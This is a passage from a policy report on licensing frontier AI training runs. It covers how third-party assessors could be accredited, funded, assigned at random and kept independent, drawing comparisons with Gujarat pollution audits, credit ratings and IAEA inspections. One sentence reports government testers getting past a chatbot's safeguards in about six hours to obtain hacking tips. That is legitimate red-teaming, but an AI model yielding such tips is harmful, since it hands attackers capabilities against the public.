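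Planted flaws partly solve the difficulty CDT describes, because the examiners know the answers. But chemists know which weapons to look for, whereas a new model may be dangerous in a way no examiner has thought of, so a firm could pass every test and still miss the danger. The examiners would also need new files each time, since candidates would soon learn the old ones, and writing a convincing file would take much of the scarce expertise needed to assess one.

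The test also does not measure honesty. An AI assessor knows whose file it is reading and who is paying, whereas an OPCW laboratory receives coded samples and does not depend on the suspected country for income. The assessor would probably try hardest when it knew it was being tested, so the accreditor should occasionally plant a flaw in a real application, with the developer's agreement, and remove it before the licensing body decides.

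### Four possible accreditors

Any of four institutions could run such a test. No treaty settles the details, but each would probably work roughly as follows:

| Step | Licensing body | National authorities | Professional board | Joint panel of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The assessor applies directly | The assessor applies to its home government | The assessor applies to the board and pays a fee | The home government nominates the assessor |
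| Competence test | One test for all | Each country sets its own, unless a treaty fixes one | Practitioners write the test | The states agree on one test |
| Supervision | International staff read the assessor's files | The home authority inspects, and foreign accreditors visit every few years | The board's inspectors read the files | Mixed teams from several states read the files |
| Suspension | One decision applies everywhere | The home authority decides, and other countries can stop recognising its decisions | The board decides, subject to any government that oversees it | The states vote |
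| Appeal | A tribunal under the treaty | National courts | A hearing panel, then a court or government | Arbitrators from states outside the panel |

The licensing body has the strongest claim in principle to accredit assessors, because it would suffer most from a bad attestation and would have no national firm to protect. Making it the accreditor would also prevent assessors from seeking out a lenient one. But to supervise an assessor properly, its staff would have to read notes about a developer's training methods, which Trager and colleagues want to keep from international officials. The body would also need enough assessors to keep applications moving, so it might hesitate to suspend one during a busy year.

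National authorities could see those secrets and could start soonest, since many countries already have accreditors. Their independence is less certain. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI standards centre, part of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. If such a centre accredited assessors, foreign governments would wonder whether the White House could protect a friendly firm or remove an awkward one.

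A professional board would probably understand the work best and could update its tests fastest. But someone has to appoint its members, and an American board would look no more neutral to the Chinese government than an American ministry would. Its members would also come from a small community where many people have worked for the developers or hope to.

On a joint panel, rival states would share the decisions, and the voting rule would matter most. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, outlines the institute's proposed treaty against superintelligence. The treaty would give an executive council, initially the United States and China, power to act by unanimous consent. If accreditation worked this way, either country could veto every assessor from the other. If suspension also required unanimity, each could block the suspension of its own assessors,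 however badly they worked.

The panel could avoid both problems by putting fewer decisions to a vote. Any firm that passed the common test and met published independence rules would qualify automatically, unless the panel agreed to exclude it. The panel's chief inspector could immediately suspend a firm for a limited period, just as the carbon market's board could provisionally suspend one. MIRI's treaty would similarly give the director-general of its technical body emergency power to change key thresholds for up to thirty days.

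### When rivals accredit their own firms

Without a treaty, the United States would most likely accredit American assessors, China would accredit Chinese ones, and each assessor would examine only developers from its own country. Both governments would then have a reason to be lenient. If the United States suspended an assessor and delayed an American training run by three months, Chinese developers would gain three months, and vice versa. Each government could also point to the other's leniency to justify its own.

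Ordinary mutual recognition would make this worse, because the licensing body could trust the system only as much as it trusted the weakest accreditor. Peer visits every few years work well for bicycle frames because neither country gains much by accrediting a bad laboratory, and a buyer can always test the frame again. But a country could gain a lot by accrediting a bad assessor of training runs, and a training run can't always be tested again.

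Dividing the work seems better than choosing one accreditor. The home authority could receive applications, vet staff for security and inspect the files that contain trade secrets. An international team would write and mark the proficiency test, using invented files so that no real developer would have to reveal anything to the team. Equally competent Chinese and American assessors could then earn the same grade, as chemical laboratories in both countries already do. The licensing body would keep the list of approved assessors and could remove a firm for failing the test, even if its government objected.

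Under this division, the home authority would be mainly responsible for checking that assessors are honest, and rivals would trust that check least. The licensing body should therefore have the right to send one foreign inspector with the home authority's team when the team reads an assessor's notes. The EU already uses mixed teams when it designates notified bodies, and China has let American inspectors read audit files. Both powers would find this intrusive, but much less intrusive than a foreign inspection of the developer.

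The scheme would also have to deal with assessors already working when it began. By January 2027 six of the largest American AI companies should each have an outside auditor that no accreditor has approved. Those auditors will know their clients better than any newcomer, and the companies will ask to keep them. The EU made every existing notified body apply again after the PIP scandal. An AI scheme should require existing auditors to apply for accreditation from the start, and set a date after which it rejects attestations from firms that have not passed.

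## Keeping assessors independent of the developers who pay them

A competent assessor can still write a lenient report. A test with planted flaws would show whether a firm can find a missing computer cluster, but not whether it would report one if the client paid it $4 million a year. A lenient attestation could be worse than none, because the developer could point to it after an accident. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* similarly warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

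### Where dependence comes from

Fees are the most obvious reason for an assessor to please a developer, but there are others, and each needs its own safeguard.

| Source of dependence | Main safeguard | What the safeguard leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Someone other than the developer pays | The new payer may also prefer a lenient report |
| Hope of future work | Someone other than the developer chooses the assessor | The assessor may want other business from the developer |
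| Continued access | The licence guarantees access | Staff can still be slow and unhelpful |
| Shares and job moves | Bans on shares, and waiting periods between jobs | Relatives' shares and unspoken hopes of a job |
| Friendship and shared outlook | Disclosure, and team members from other fields | Assumptions that the whole field shares |
| Pressure from the home government | Foreign back-checks and money from several countries | Threats that officials make in private |

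An assessor that charges nothing, such as METR, still needs the developer to grant it access. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part voluntarily, so an assessor who wants to see the next model may avoid findings that could stop the developer from inviting it back. A licence would reduce this pressure because the developer could not start training without an attestation. But the developer could still refuse a strict firm and invite a more lenient one, so the scheme should give the right of access to the assessor it assigns. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also proposes giving assessors a protected way to report interference and punishing companies that retaliate.

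Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer and still own shares in it, which they may be unable to sell if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead assessor from directly owning shares in the company under assessment, but would let other team members keep their shares if they disclosed them. They leave harder cases open, such as an index fund that includes the developer. A licensing scheme should also cover shares in rival developers. An assessor who owns $3 million of a competitor's stock could gain from an unfairly harsh report that delays the run.

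An assessor who hopes to join the developer next year has a similar reason to be lenient. Rules can require a waiting period before people move from assessor to developer or from developer to assessor. But Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on assessing frontier AI, and a long wait could deter some people from becoming assessors. A one-year wait, with a ban on discussing jobs during an assessment, seems a reasonable compromise, although assessors could still hope for an offer later.

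Friendship and shared beliefs are harder to regulate. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticises the job moves and shared donors among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. One METR board member used to advise Transluce, another evaluation organisation, and the chief executive of Guidelight once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such ties do not show that anyone softened a report, and METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reports in public. But people who have worked together may share assumptions without noticing. If assessors and developers sincerely believe that a careful company should stay ahead of careless ones, they may give that company the benefit of the doubt. A team member from banking security or nuclear inspection might question this assumption, which a disclosure form would not reveal.

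A government that wants its national champion to win could pressure the assessor instead of the developer. It could withhold security clearances the assessor's staff need, or cancel the firm's other contracts. Brundage and colleagues would protect an international oversight body by giving it several sources of funding and letting several governments appoint and remove its board members. These safeguards would give less protection to the assessor's own staff, who would still live and work in one country.

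### What AEF-1 requires

The AI evaluation industry's main attempt at rules on independence is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so the standard comes from the organisations that would have to follow it.

AEF-1, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, prohibits payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. A developer could pay $1 million for an assessment but could not promise another $200,000 if the model passed. It could still hire the same firm the next year because it liked the report. A licensing body that learned through disclosure that one developer supplies 60 per cent of an assessor's income would have reason for caution, but would still not know whether the report was wrong.

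Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. According to Bak-Coleman, the standard also requires disclosure when a competitor owns part of the evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it, is lenient about family and friends, and allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

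Bak-Coleman's invented example combines most of these gaps. A developer's co-founder gives his shares to his sister, who stays at the company. He starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity, and their father has also invested in the developer. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

Most of these gaps would be easy to close. A revised standard could cover the previous two years, close relatives, job offers and donors' investments, much as financial auditors must already consider their families' shares. But no standard for assessors can stop a developer from refusing future access, because the developer controls it.

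### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to reduce this kind of dependence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting factories to submit an audit every year. For the factories in the experiment, a private auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the smoke and waste water, and sent the results to the factory and the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor. The rules already included several safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

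The audits were still untrustworthy. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a full audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. The low price suggests that auditors often invented readings instead of taking them.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system, and the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

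- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

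Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. These are the approximate shares of readings within the legal limits, across all the pollutants:

| System | According to back-checks | According to auditors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| New system | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

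The new system therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about four-fifths. Under the old system, auditors often reported that dust in the factories' smoke was just below the limit when it was actually above. They put 73 per cent of dust readings just below the limit (between 75 and 100 per cent of it), but back-checkers found only 19 per cent there. Auditors reported 7 per cent of readings above the limit, while back-checkers found 59 per cent. Some misreporting continued under the new system, with auditors putting 39 per cent of dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

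Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit under the new system than under the old one, so better firms joining the new system cannot explain the results. The auditors knew how to measure pollution, and they reported it more honestly when the factory no longer chose them and someone might check their work.

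A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of this difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

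The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed, probably because of how the regulator enforced those limits. It threatened to close a factory, or cut off its electricity or water, in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports led factories to pollute less mainly where they expected the regulator to act. An AI developer would similarly have little reason to fix a fault if the licensing body approved every application.

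Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the extra cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300.

### What carries over to AI

Every factory in the new system had a randomly assigned auditor who was paid from the pool and might be back-checked, so no one can tell from the experiment how much each change contributed, or whether the higher pay mattered in itself. The accuracy bonus began a year later, when the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. That suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomly withhold it from some auditors for comparison.

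Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If auditors had received higher pay without back-checks, they could have kept the money or passed some of it back to the factory. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have attracted clients even with back-checks. This argument is plausible, and it is a reason not to copy only the cheapest part. The experiment gives little support to a licensing scheme that sets up a central pool but lets developers choose their assessors.

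The Gujarat auditors covered hundreds of factories, and anyone with the right equipment could measure the pollutants. An AI back-checker could similarly rerun a hacking test or inspect a data centre's access controls, but a capability forecast cannot be checked against a measurement until training begins. An accuracy bonus would therefore be unsuitable for forecasts, because each assessor would try to guess what the back-checker would write.

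Assessors also need longer to learn about an AI developer than auditors need to learn about a textile factory. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year where learning takes longer. They warn that auditors and back-checkers might begin to collude if a scheme lasted longer than their two-year experiment. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the back-checks could not take over the audits, because the rules gave them a separate class of factories. Organisations that back-check AI assessments should likewise be unable to win the assessment contract.

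### Credit ratings paid for by issuers

Credit ratings resemble capability forecasts more than pollution readings do. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and they can be too generous without stating a false fact. The borrower usually pays for the rating. Investors used to pay, but the two agencies switched to charging borrowers at different times in the 1970s.

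In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared Moody's and S&P's ratings before and after S&P began charging issuers in 1974. While Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, S&P's ratings were lower. After the change, they rose to about the same level as Moody's. S&P became more generous only towards bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, which were those that promised higher fees or came from weaker borrowers.

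Duflo and colleagues cite two later comparisons. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by one agency that charged issuers and another that charged investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of loans or bonds. The team that monitored these ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

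None of these studies assigned payers at random, and a higher rating is not necessarily wrong. But the bias appears where the commercial incentive is strongest, and Griffin and Tang's result suggests that it can affect one department more than another. These findings and the Gujarat experiment are good reasons not to let a developer choose and pay the assessor of its own forecast.

### Who could pay

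Letting the client pay is the simplest arrangement, and the developer can certainly afford it. Regulators in other fields limit the resulting dependence by capping each client's share of a firm's fees, typically at 10 or 15 per cent. The calculation for a 15 per cent cap is short:

1 ÷ 0.15 = 6.67

An assessor would therefore need at least seven clients, assuming they all paid the same and it had no other income. If one client paid twice as much as each of the others, it would need thirteen. The six companies that signed the White House Accord would not be enough even if they all hired the same firm, because at least one would pay 16.7 per cent or more of the firm's fees. If there were ten developers in the world and each hired one assessor, only one firm could have seven clients, so the cap would create a monopoly in assessment.

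A large accounting firm with thousands of other clients would easily meet the cap, but it might also want to sell the developer other services. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher cap. A high cap would allow much of the dependence it is meant to prevent, so changing who pays seems better.

Under an industry levy, all developers would pay into a common fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On their 2025 figures, that would be about $10 million to $50 million a year for each leading company. Ten developers paying the lowest amount would raise $100 million, far more than the cost of ten assessments at several million dollars each. The fund could also pay for back-checks and training.

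A fund run by an independent non-profit would choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry group, to start it. That might raise money quickly, but developers who contribute voluntarily could threaten to stop if the assessors became too strict. A licence could instead require developers to contribute. The amount they pay should not depend on how many licences the licensing body approves, or the fund would lose money whenever developers expected refusals and stopped applying.

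Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from an association that more than twenty entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association grew into the first TÜV. Its founders had good reason to pay for strict inspections because their own breweries might explode. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would mostly harm people outside the company, so developers have less reason to be strict with one another.

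Insurers have to pay when an insured company causes damage, so they have a reason to want accurate assessments. Koivula and Tlaie think insurers could reward good assessments with lower premiums, but note that systemic risks are much harder to insure than car accidents. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for everyday risks from using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. An insurer also cannot lose more than it owns, so one with $5 billion in capital would lose no more in a disaster costing $500 billion than in one costing $5 billion. Insurers could usefully pay for some checks on released products, but a training licence mainly concerns the risks they are least able to cover.

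State funding would end assessors' dependence on developers' money, but unless many states contributed, a government could cut the budget of an assessor that delayed its favourite company. Taxpayers would also pay for a check that some of the world's richest companies need for their own projects.

Philanthropy has paid for much of the field so far. It lets assessors work before any law exists, and donors can support methods that no client would buy. Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small for a permanent system. A single organisation can now raise a great deal, as METR did with its $71 million, but donors can stop giving at any time. Some donors may also own part of an AI company, in which case the assessor's funding would still come from someone with a stake in a developer's success.

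Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular payment model, because evidence on the alternatives is so limited, but they wanted progress towards new ones by the end of 2026. A compulsory levy looks best for routine licence assessments, because it takes the money from the industry without letting any single developer direct it. Philanthropy could still pay for research on better tests.

### The clearinghouse proposal

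In September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a similar idea for the United States in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*. A federal clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and decide which auditor examines which developer. The government would directly oversee the audit firms, and the funding would help new firms enter the market.

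Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors to do the work partly because they expect American regulators to become less independent. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have limited federal agencies' independence and expertise and exposed the agencies to more partisan influence. They want Congress to make sure agencies can still supervise private assessors.

Unlike AEF-1 and the White House Accord, the plan stops developers from choosing their own auditors. Its main weakness is that joining is optional. A developer with a hidden training run would have a strong reason to stay out, and one that disliked its auditor could presumably leave. A licence would solve this by making the clearinghouse the only way to get a valid attestation.

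Concentrating so much power in one institution is also risky, because anyone who gained control of it could decide who may work as an assessor, how much they earn and which developers they examine. An international scheme should therefore separate accreditation from assignment, and assign assessors by a public random draw so that officials have less to decide.

Suppose five firms are accredited when the hypothetical developer applies for its licence. One lacks expertise in capability forecasts and another helped to prepare the file, so the draw would be among the other three. The firm drawn would examine the developer's applications for three years. The developer could object to a firm only by giving reasons, such as a leak of another client's secrets, and the licensing body would publish a summary of the objection. If only one or two firms were eligible, the draw would do little to protect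 independence, because the developer could build ties with them in advance. Assignment therefore works best once the levy has helped more firms to qualify.

A random draw might also choose a firm that knows the developer's technology less well than another firm does. That is a drawback, but carbon-market validators and classification societies show the problems that can arise when companies choose their own assessors. Secrecy would also limit the draw, since a government might refuse to let foreign assessors see its developers' files. The draw would then have to be among domestic firms, with foreign back-checkers examining the parts that secrecy allows.

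### When shading a report pays

Assignment and pooled payment reduce the reward for leniency, but the scheme also needs a penalty. A simple calculation shows how large it should be. Let *B* be the assessor's gain from pleasing the developer, *p* the chance of a back-check, *d* the chance that a back-check finds the fault, and *L* the assessor's loss if someone catches it. Shading the report does not pay if:

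*p* × *d* × *L* > *B*

Suppose that pleasing the developer would bring the assessor $20 million in future profit. The chance of a back-check is 20 per cent, as in Gujarat, and a back-check has an 80 per cent chance of finding the fault. To deter the assessor, the expected loss from being caught, 0.2 × 0.8 × *L*, must exceed $20 million, so *L*, the loss if caught, must exceed $125 million.

This assumes that the assessor cares only about money and gives equal weight to a certain gain and an expected loss of the same size. It also assumes that the assessor keeps the $20 million even if caught, that only a back-check can expose the assessor, and that *L* includes every later consequence, such as fines and lost contracts. An honest assessor would not need the threat of a penalty, and the risk that an employee might speak out would lower the penalty required.

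Few specialist assessors could lose $125 million. If a firm's assets and future profits were worth $30 million, a fine above that amount would deter it no more than a $30 million fine, because either would bankrupt it. The chance of a back-check would then have to rise to more than 83 per cent. Back-checking that often would have been expensive across hundreds of factories in Gujarat, but an AI licensing body with about ten applications a year could back-check every one.

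Personal penalties would also help, because an employee may collect this year's bonus and leave before the firm pays a fine. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improve when the lead auditor must personally sign the findings. A licensing scheme could require the same of lead assessors and ban from the profession anyone who signs a dishonest report.

Back-checks work less well for capability forecasts, where the second assessor may be unable to tell a generous judgement from an honest one. If *d* were only 0.2, the required loss would still be more than $100 million even if every application were back-checked. Reducing *B*, the assessor's gain from pleasing the developer, is more practical. If the developer could neither choose nor pay the assessor, and *B* fell to $2 million, the required loss would fall to $10 million.

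## Using government institutes or the licensing body's own inspectors instead

Most of these safeguards would be unnecessary if assessors had no clients. The licensing body could employ its own inspectors, or governments could have their AI institutes examine developers' files.

### The case for public inspectors

A training licence lets a company expose people to a risk they never agreed to, so a public authority should decide whether to grant the licence. An assessor who chooses which records to sample, or who calls a forecasting method "reasonable", makes part of that decision. Public inspectors who make these choices answer to governments. They can also have powers that a government would hesitate to give a company, such as entering a building without permission.

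Other industries use private assessors largely because there is so much to inspect, but Belfield expects frontier AI regulators to deal with only five to ten companies. Each would be capable of one or two frontier training runs a year, which means at most 20 applications a year.

Using public inspectors would also keep developers' secrets in fewer organisations. A private firm may store them on its own computers while also working for rival developers. Public inspectors could work under secrecy laws that carry prison sentences, and they would not depend on the developer for future business.

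The PIP scandal supports the case for government inspection, since public inspectors found the wrong gel after the private auditors had missed it. Reports of ruptures had given the inspectors a reason to look, but the inspectors also did not depend on PIP for fees.

These options work only if public bodies can hire the right people and see the evidence. The IAEA has employed its own nuclear inspectors for decades, and its experience shows that both are hard.

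### How the nuclear inspectorate works

The IAEA recruits inspectors through open competition. Its statute puts competence and integrity first and a wide spread of nationalities second. The IAEA's job advertisement *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025) offered a three-year contract and gave candidates seven weeks to apply. The IAEA says new inspectors have had to take an intensive three-month course with an exam.

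The IAEA as a whole received an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy between mid-2023 and mid-2025, according to its *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025). Yet 199 of its 1,335 professional posts were empty in June 2025, partly because a tight budget had delayed recruitment.

A country can reject individual inspectors. Under the IAEA's model agreement for states without nuclear weapons, the director general sends the government each inspector's name, nationality and qualifications. The government has 30 days to reply and can also withdraw its consent later. If it refuses or withdraws consent, the agency must propose someone else, and it can only refer repeated refusals to its board.

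Iran used this right in September 2023. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Grossi (2023) protested that Iran had removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country, but acknowledged that the agreement formally allowed this. A diplomat quoted in Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023) said Iran had rejected all the French and German inspectors, and that the team already had no American or British members.

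An AI treaty would probably need to let states object to individual inspectors, since neither the United States nor China would admit just anyone to its leading data centres. But the treaty should limit how many inspectors a state can reject and forbid it to remove one during a training run, except for misconduct. Otherwise a government could wait to see which inspectors were good at finding problems and then exclude them.

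Nuclear inspectors can measure much of what they need to know. They count and weigh material, take samples and check the plant's instruments, and they can use their own equipment. Where the state agrees, they also install cameras and seals. They then compare the plant's records with what is there. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find 518 kg, the "material unaccounted for" is:

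500 + 200 − 180 − 518 = 2 kg

The inspectors report the missing 2 kg with a margin of error. If their instruments could easily be wrong by 3 kg, the difference may be only a measurement error.

AI inspectors could do similar accounting for chips, but they would have the same trouble with capability forecasts as private assessors.

The model agreement also caps routine inspections. A reactor can receive up to one-sixth of a person-year of inspection annually. For a plant that handles *E* kilograms of plutonium, the annual cap is 30 × √*E* person-days or one and a half person-years, whichever is greater. A plant with 400 kg could receive up to 600 person-days and one with 1,600 kg up to 1,200. A cap reassures governments that inspectors will not take over a site, but an AI treaty should not set one until inspectors know how long the work takes.

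### The inspectorate's staff and money

The IAEA has about 350 inspectors, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. They belong to a safeguards department that had more than 800 people in 2017, according to the IAEA's *Faces of Safeguards*. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023. That is only about 40 days each, because much of the work happens in offices and laboratories. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites.

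*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allots €171.4 million a year to nuclear verification, or 39 per cent of the operating budget. That is about €490,000 per inspector, including equipment, laboratories and support staff. Member states refused any increase in the overall budget, even to cover inflation, although the agency was inspecting a record amount of nuclear material. Some also pay late, and the EU complained that €124.2 million, nearly a third of the contributions due for 2025, was still outstanding.

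International inspectors can also lose access completely. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in July 2025, after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear facilities. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement from June, notes that the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material it had been unable to verify, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. An AI licensing body could withhold a licence if its inspectors lost access, but it would not know whether the developer was training a model anyway.

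### What government AI institutes can do

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, is one of the largest government bodies that test frontier models. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding. Its researchers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. They took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Claude Mythos, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

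The British government's AI institute has no regulatory power, and developers do not tell its researchers how they train their leading models, which is the information a training licence depends on. METR, a private organisation, has seen more of this information at Anthropic than the institute's researchers normally see at any developer. Working for a government does not guarantee assessors access, because access depends on what the law requires or the company allows.

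The American centre is much weaker. The New York Times put its 2026 funding at about $10 million. PBS News reported that the government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) called it tiny and noted that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In June a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until Congress passes such a law, the administration can reorganise the centre largely as it likes.

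American testing is also voluntary. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Participating developers give the government up to 30 days with a model that exceeds the threshold before they release it to selected partners. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it by September. Testing 30 days before release is too late for a training licence, because training would be over.

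The institutes' international network began in November 2024 with ten founding members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Commission. China has a similar institute but was not a founding member. The network's first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so the testers did not need Meta's permission. A 2025 exercise on AI agents was mainly meant to compare testing methods. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with the companies' consent.

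The European Commission is an exception to this dependence on consent, because the AI Act lets it demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. Belfield suggests that an international agency could grow out of the network, which would first run joint tests and later try out data-centre inspections. The joint tests have begun, but the members would need new laws to inspect a data centre without its owner's consent.

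### Pay, speed and secrecy

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly so that the world need not rely entirely on governments' expertise and agility. Pay is the obvious difficulty for governments. Staff at the British institute, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. About 100 people have joined out of a sense of duty, but that may not be enough to keep them for ten years.

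Governments could afford to pay assessors more. Eighty assessors at £500,000 each would cost £40 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. But few governments want to pay an inspector several times as much as a minister. An international body with its own pay scale, funded by a compulsory levy, could avoid this problem.

Public testers can work quickly, as the British work on Mythos shows, but hiring them is slower. A body that followed the nuclear agency's practice would need months to advertise a post, choose someone and train them, and developers might release several models in that time. A private firm could hire faster or move someone from another project.

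Secrecy complicates the case for public inspectors. The British institute's interim director used to be the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the institute works with national security bodies. This experience should help it protect secrets from thieves, and a private firm might sell or lose them. But a Chinese developer would have good reason to fear that British spies would learn whatever the institute learned, and that the British government might use it.

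The nuclear agency's rules partly address this problem. The agency must not share what its inspectors learn with any state, apart from limited reports to its board, and it must ask for as little information as possible. A state can also require inspectors to read especially sensitive designs on its own premises. An AI inspectorate could use the same rules, but its inspectors would still remember a new training method they had seen.

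### National champions

A government institute may be lenient with its own country's leading developer, even without being told to, because the country's economy and armed forces may depend on that company.

Private assessors, like government institutes, can have a national reason to be lenient. A firm in California is subject to American courts and hires mostly people who live in America. If the firm also earns money from the developer, it has a commercial reason to be lenient as well. A firm with clients in many countries has more to lose from a reputation for bias, but few such firms work in frontier AI.

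The reply seems right on this point. The danger of national favouritism is a reason to put foreign assessors on the team, whoever employs the rest of it, but not a good reason to choose private assessors over public ones.

International staff also face political pressure. Heise online reports that the Bush administration wiretapped Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, because it thought him too lenient towards Iran. Large contributors can also apply pressure by delaying their payments. Still, an American president who wanted a lenient report could pressure CAISI with a phone call, whereas an international inspectorate would have other governments to back it.

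If a licensing body wrote the criteria, inspected the developer and granted the licence, no outside expert could catch its mistakes. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu makes the same criticism of the American order, under which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

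### How many people 20 applications would need

The number of assessors depends on how long an application takes, and nobody has assessed one. METR's November study of Anthropic offers a starting point. It took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks, to answer one narrow question. The estimate below makes four assumptions:

- Each application covers five subjects (compute, security, earlier tests, the capability forecast and governance), and each takes 28 person-weeks.
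- Five people visit for two weeks at each of two checkpoints, which adds 20 person-weeks.
- An assessor has 40 weeks a year for this work, after holidays and training.
- Developers submit 20 applications a year, the top of Belfield's range.

Each application therefore takes 160 person-weeks, or four person-years, and 20 applications take 80 assessors. This is about as much inspection per application as the nuclear agreement allows each year for a plant with 700 kg of plutonium. The table compares four ways to divide the work:

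| Design | Public assessors | Private assessors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The licensing body's inspectors do everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| A public team leads and hires private specialists for the model tests and forecast | 56 | 28 | 84 |
| Private assessors do the work, and public staff repeat a quarter of it | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| The home country's institute does the work, and one international inspector joins it for 20 weeks | 90 | 0 | 90 |

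In the second design, the public team spends eight extra weeks per application supervising the specialists. The totals exclude managers, lawyers and computer staff.

An all-public inspectorate of 80 people would be smaller than the British institute's current staff, so the idea is not absurd. It would need €39 million a year at the nuclear agency's cost per inspector. The work would be harder for national institutes because it would be unevenly divided among them. If American companies filed 12 of the 20 applications, CAISSI would need 48 assessors, costing about €24 million, more than twice its reported funding for 2026.

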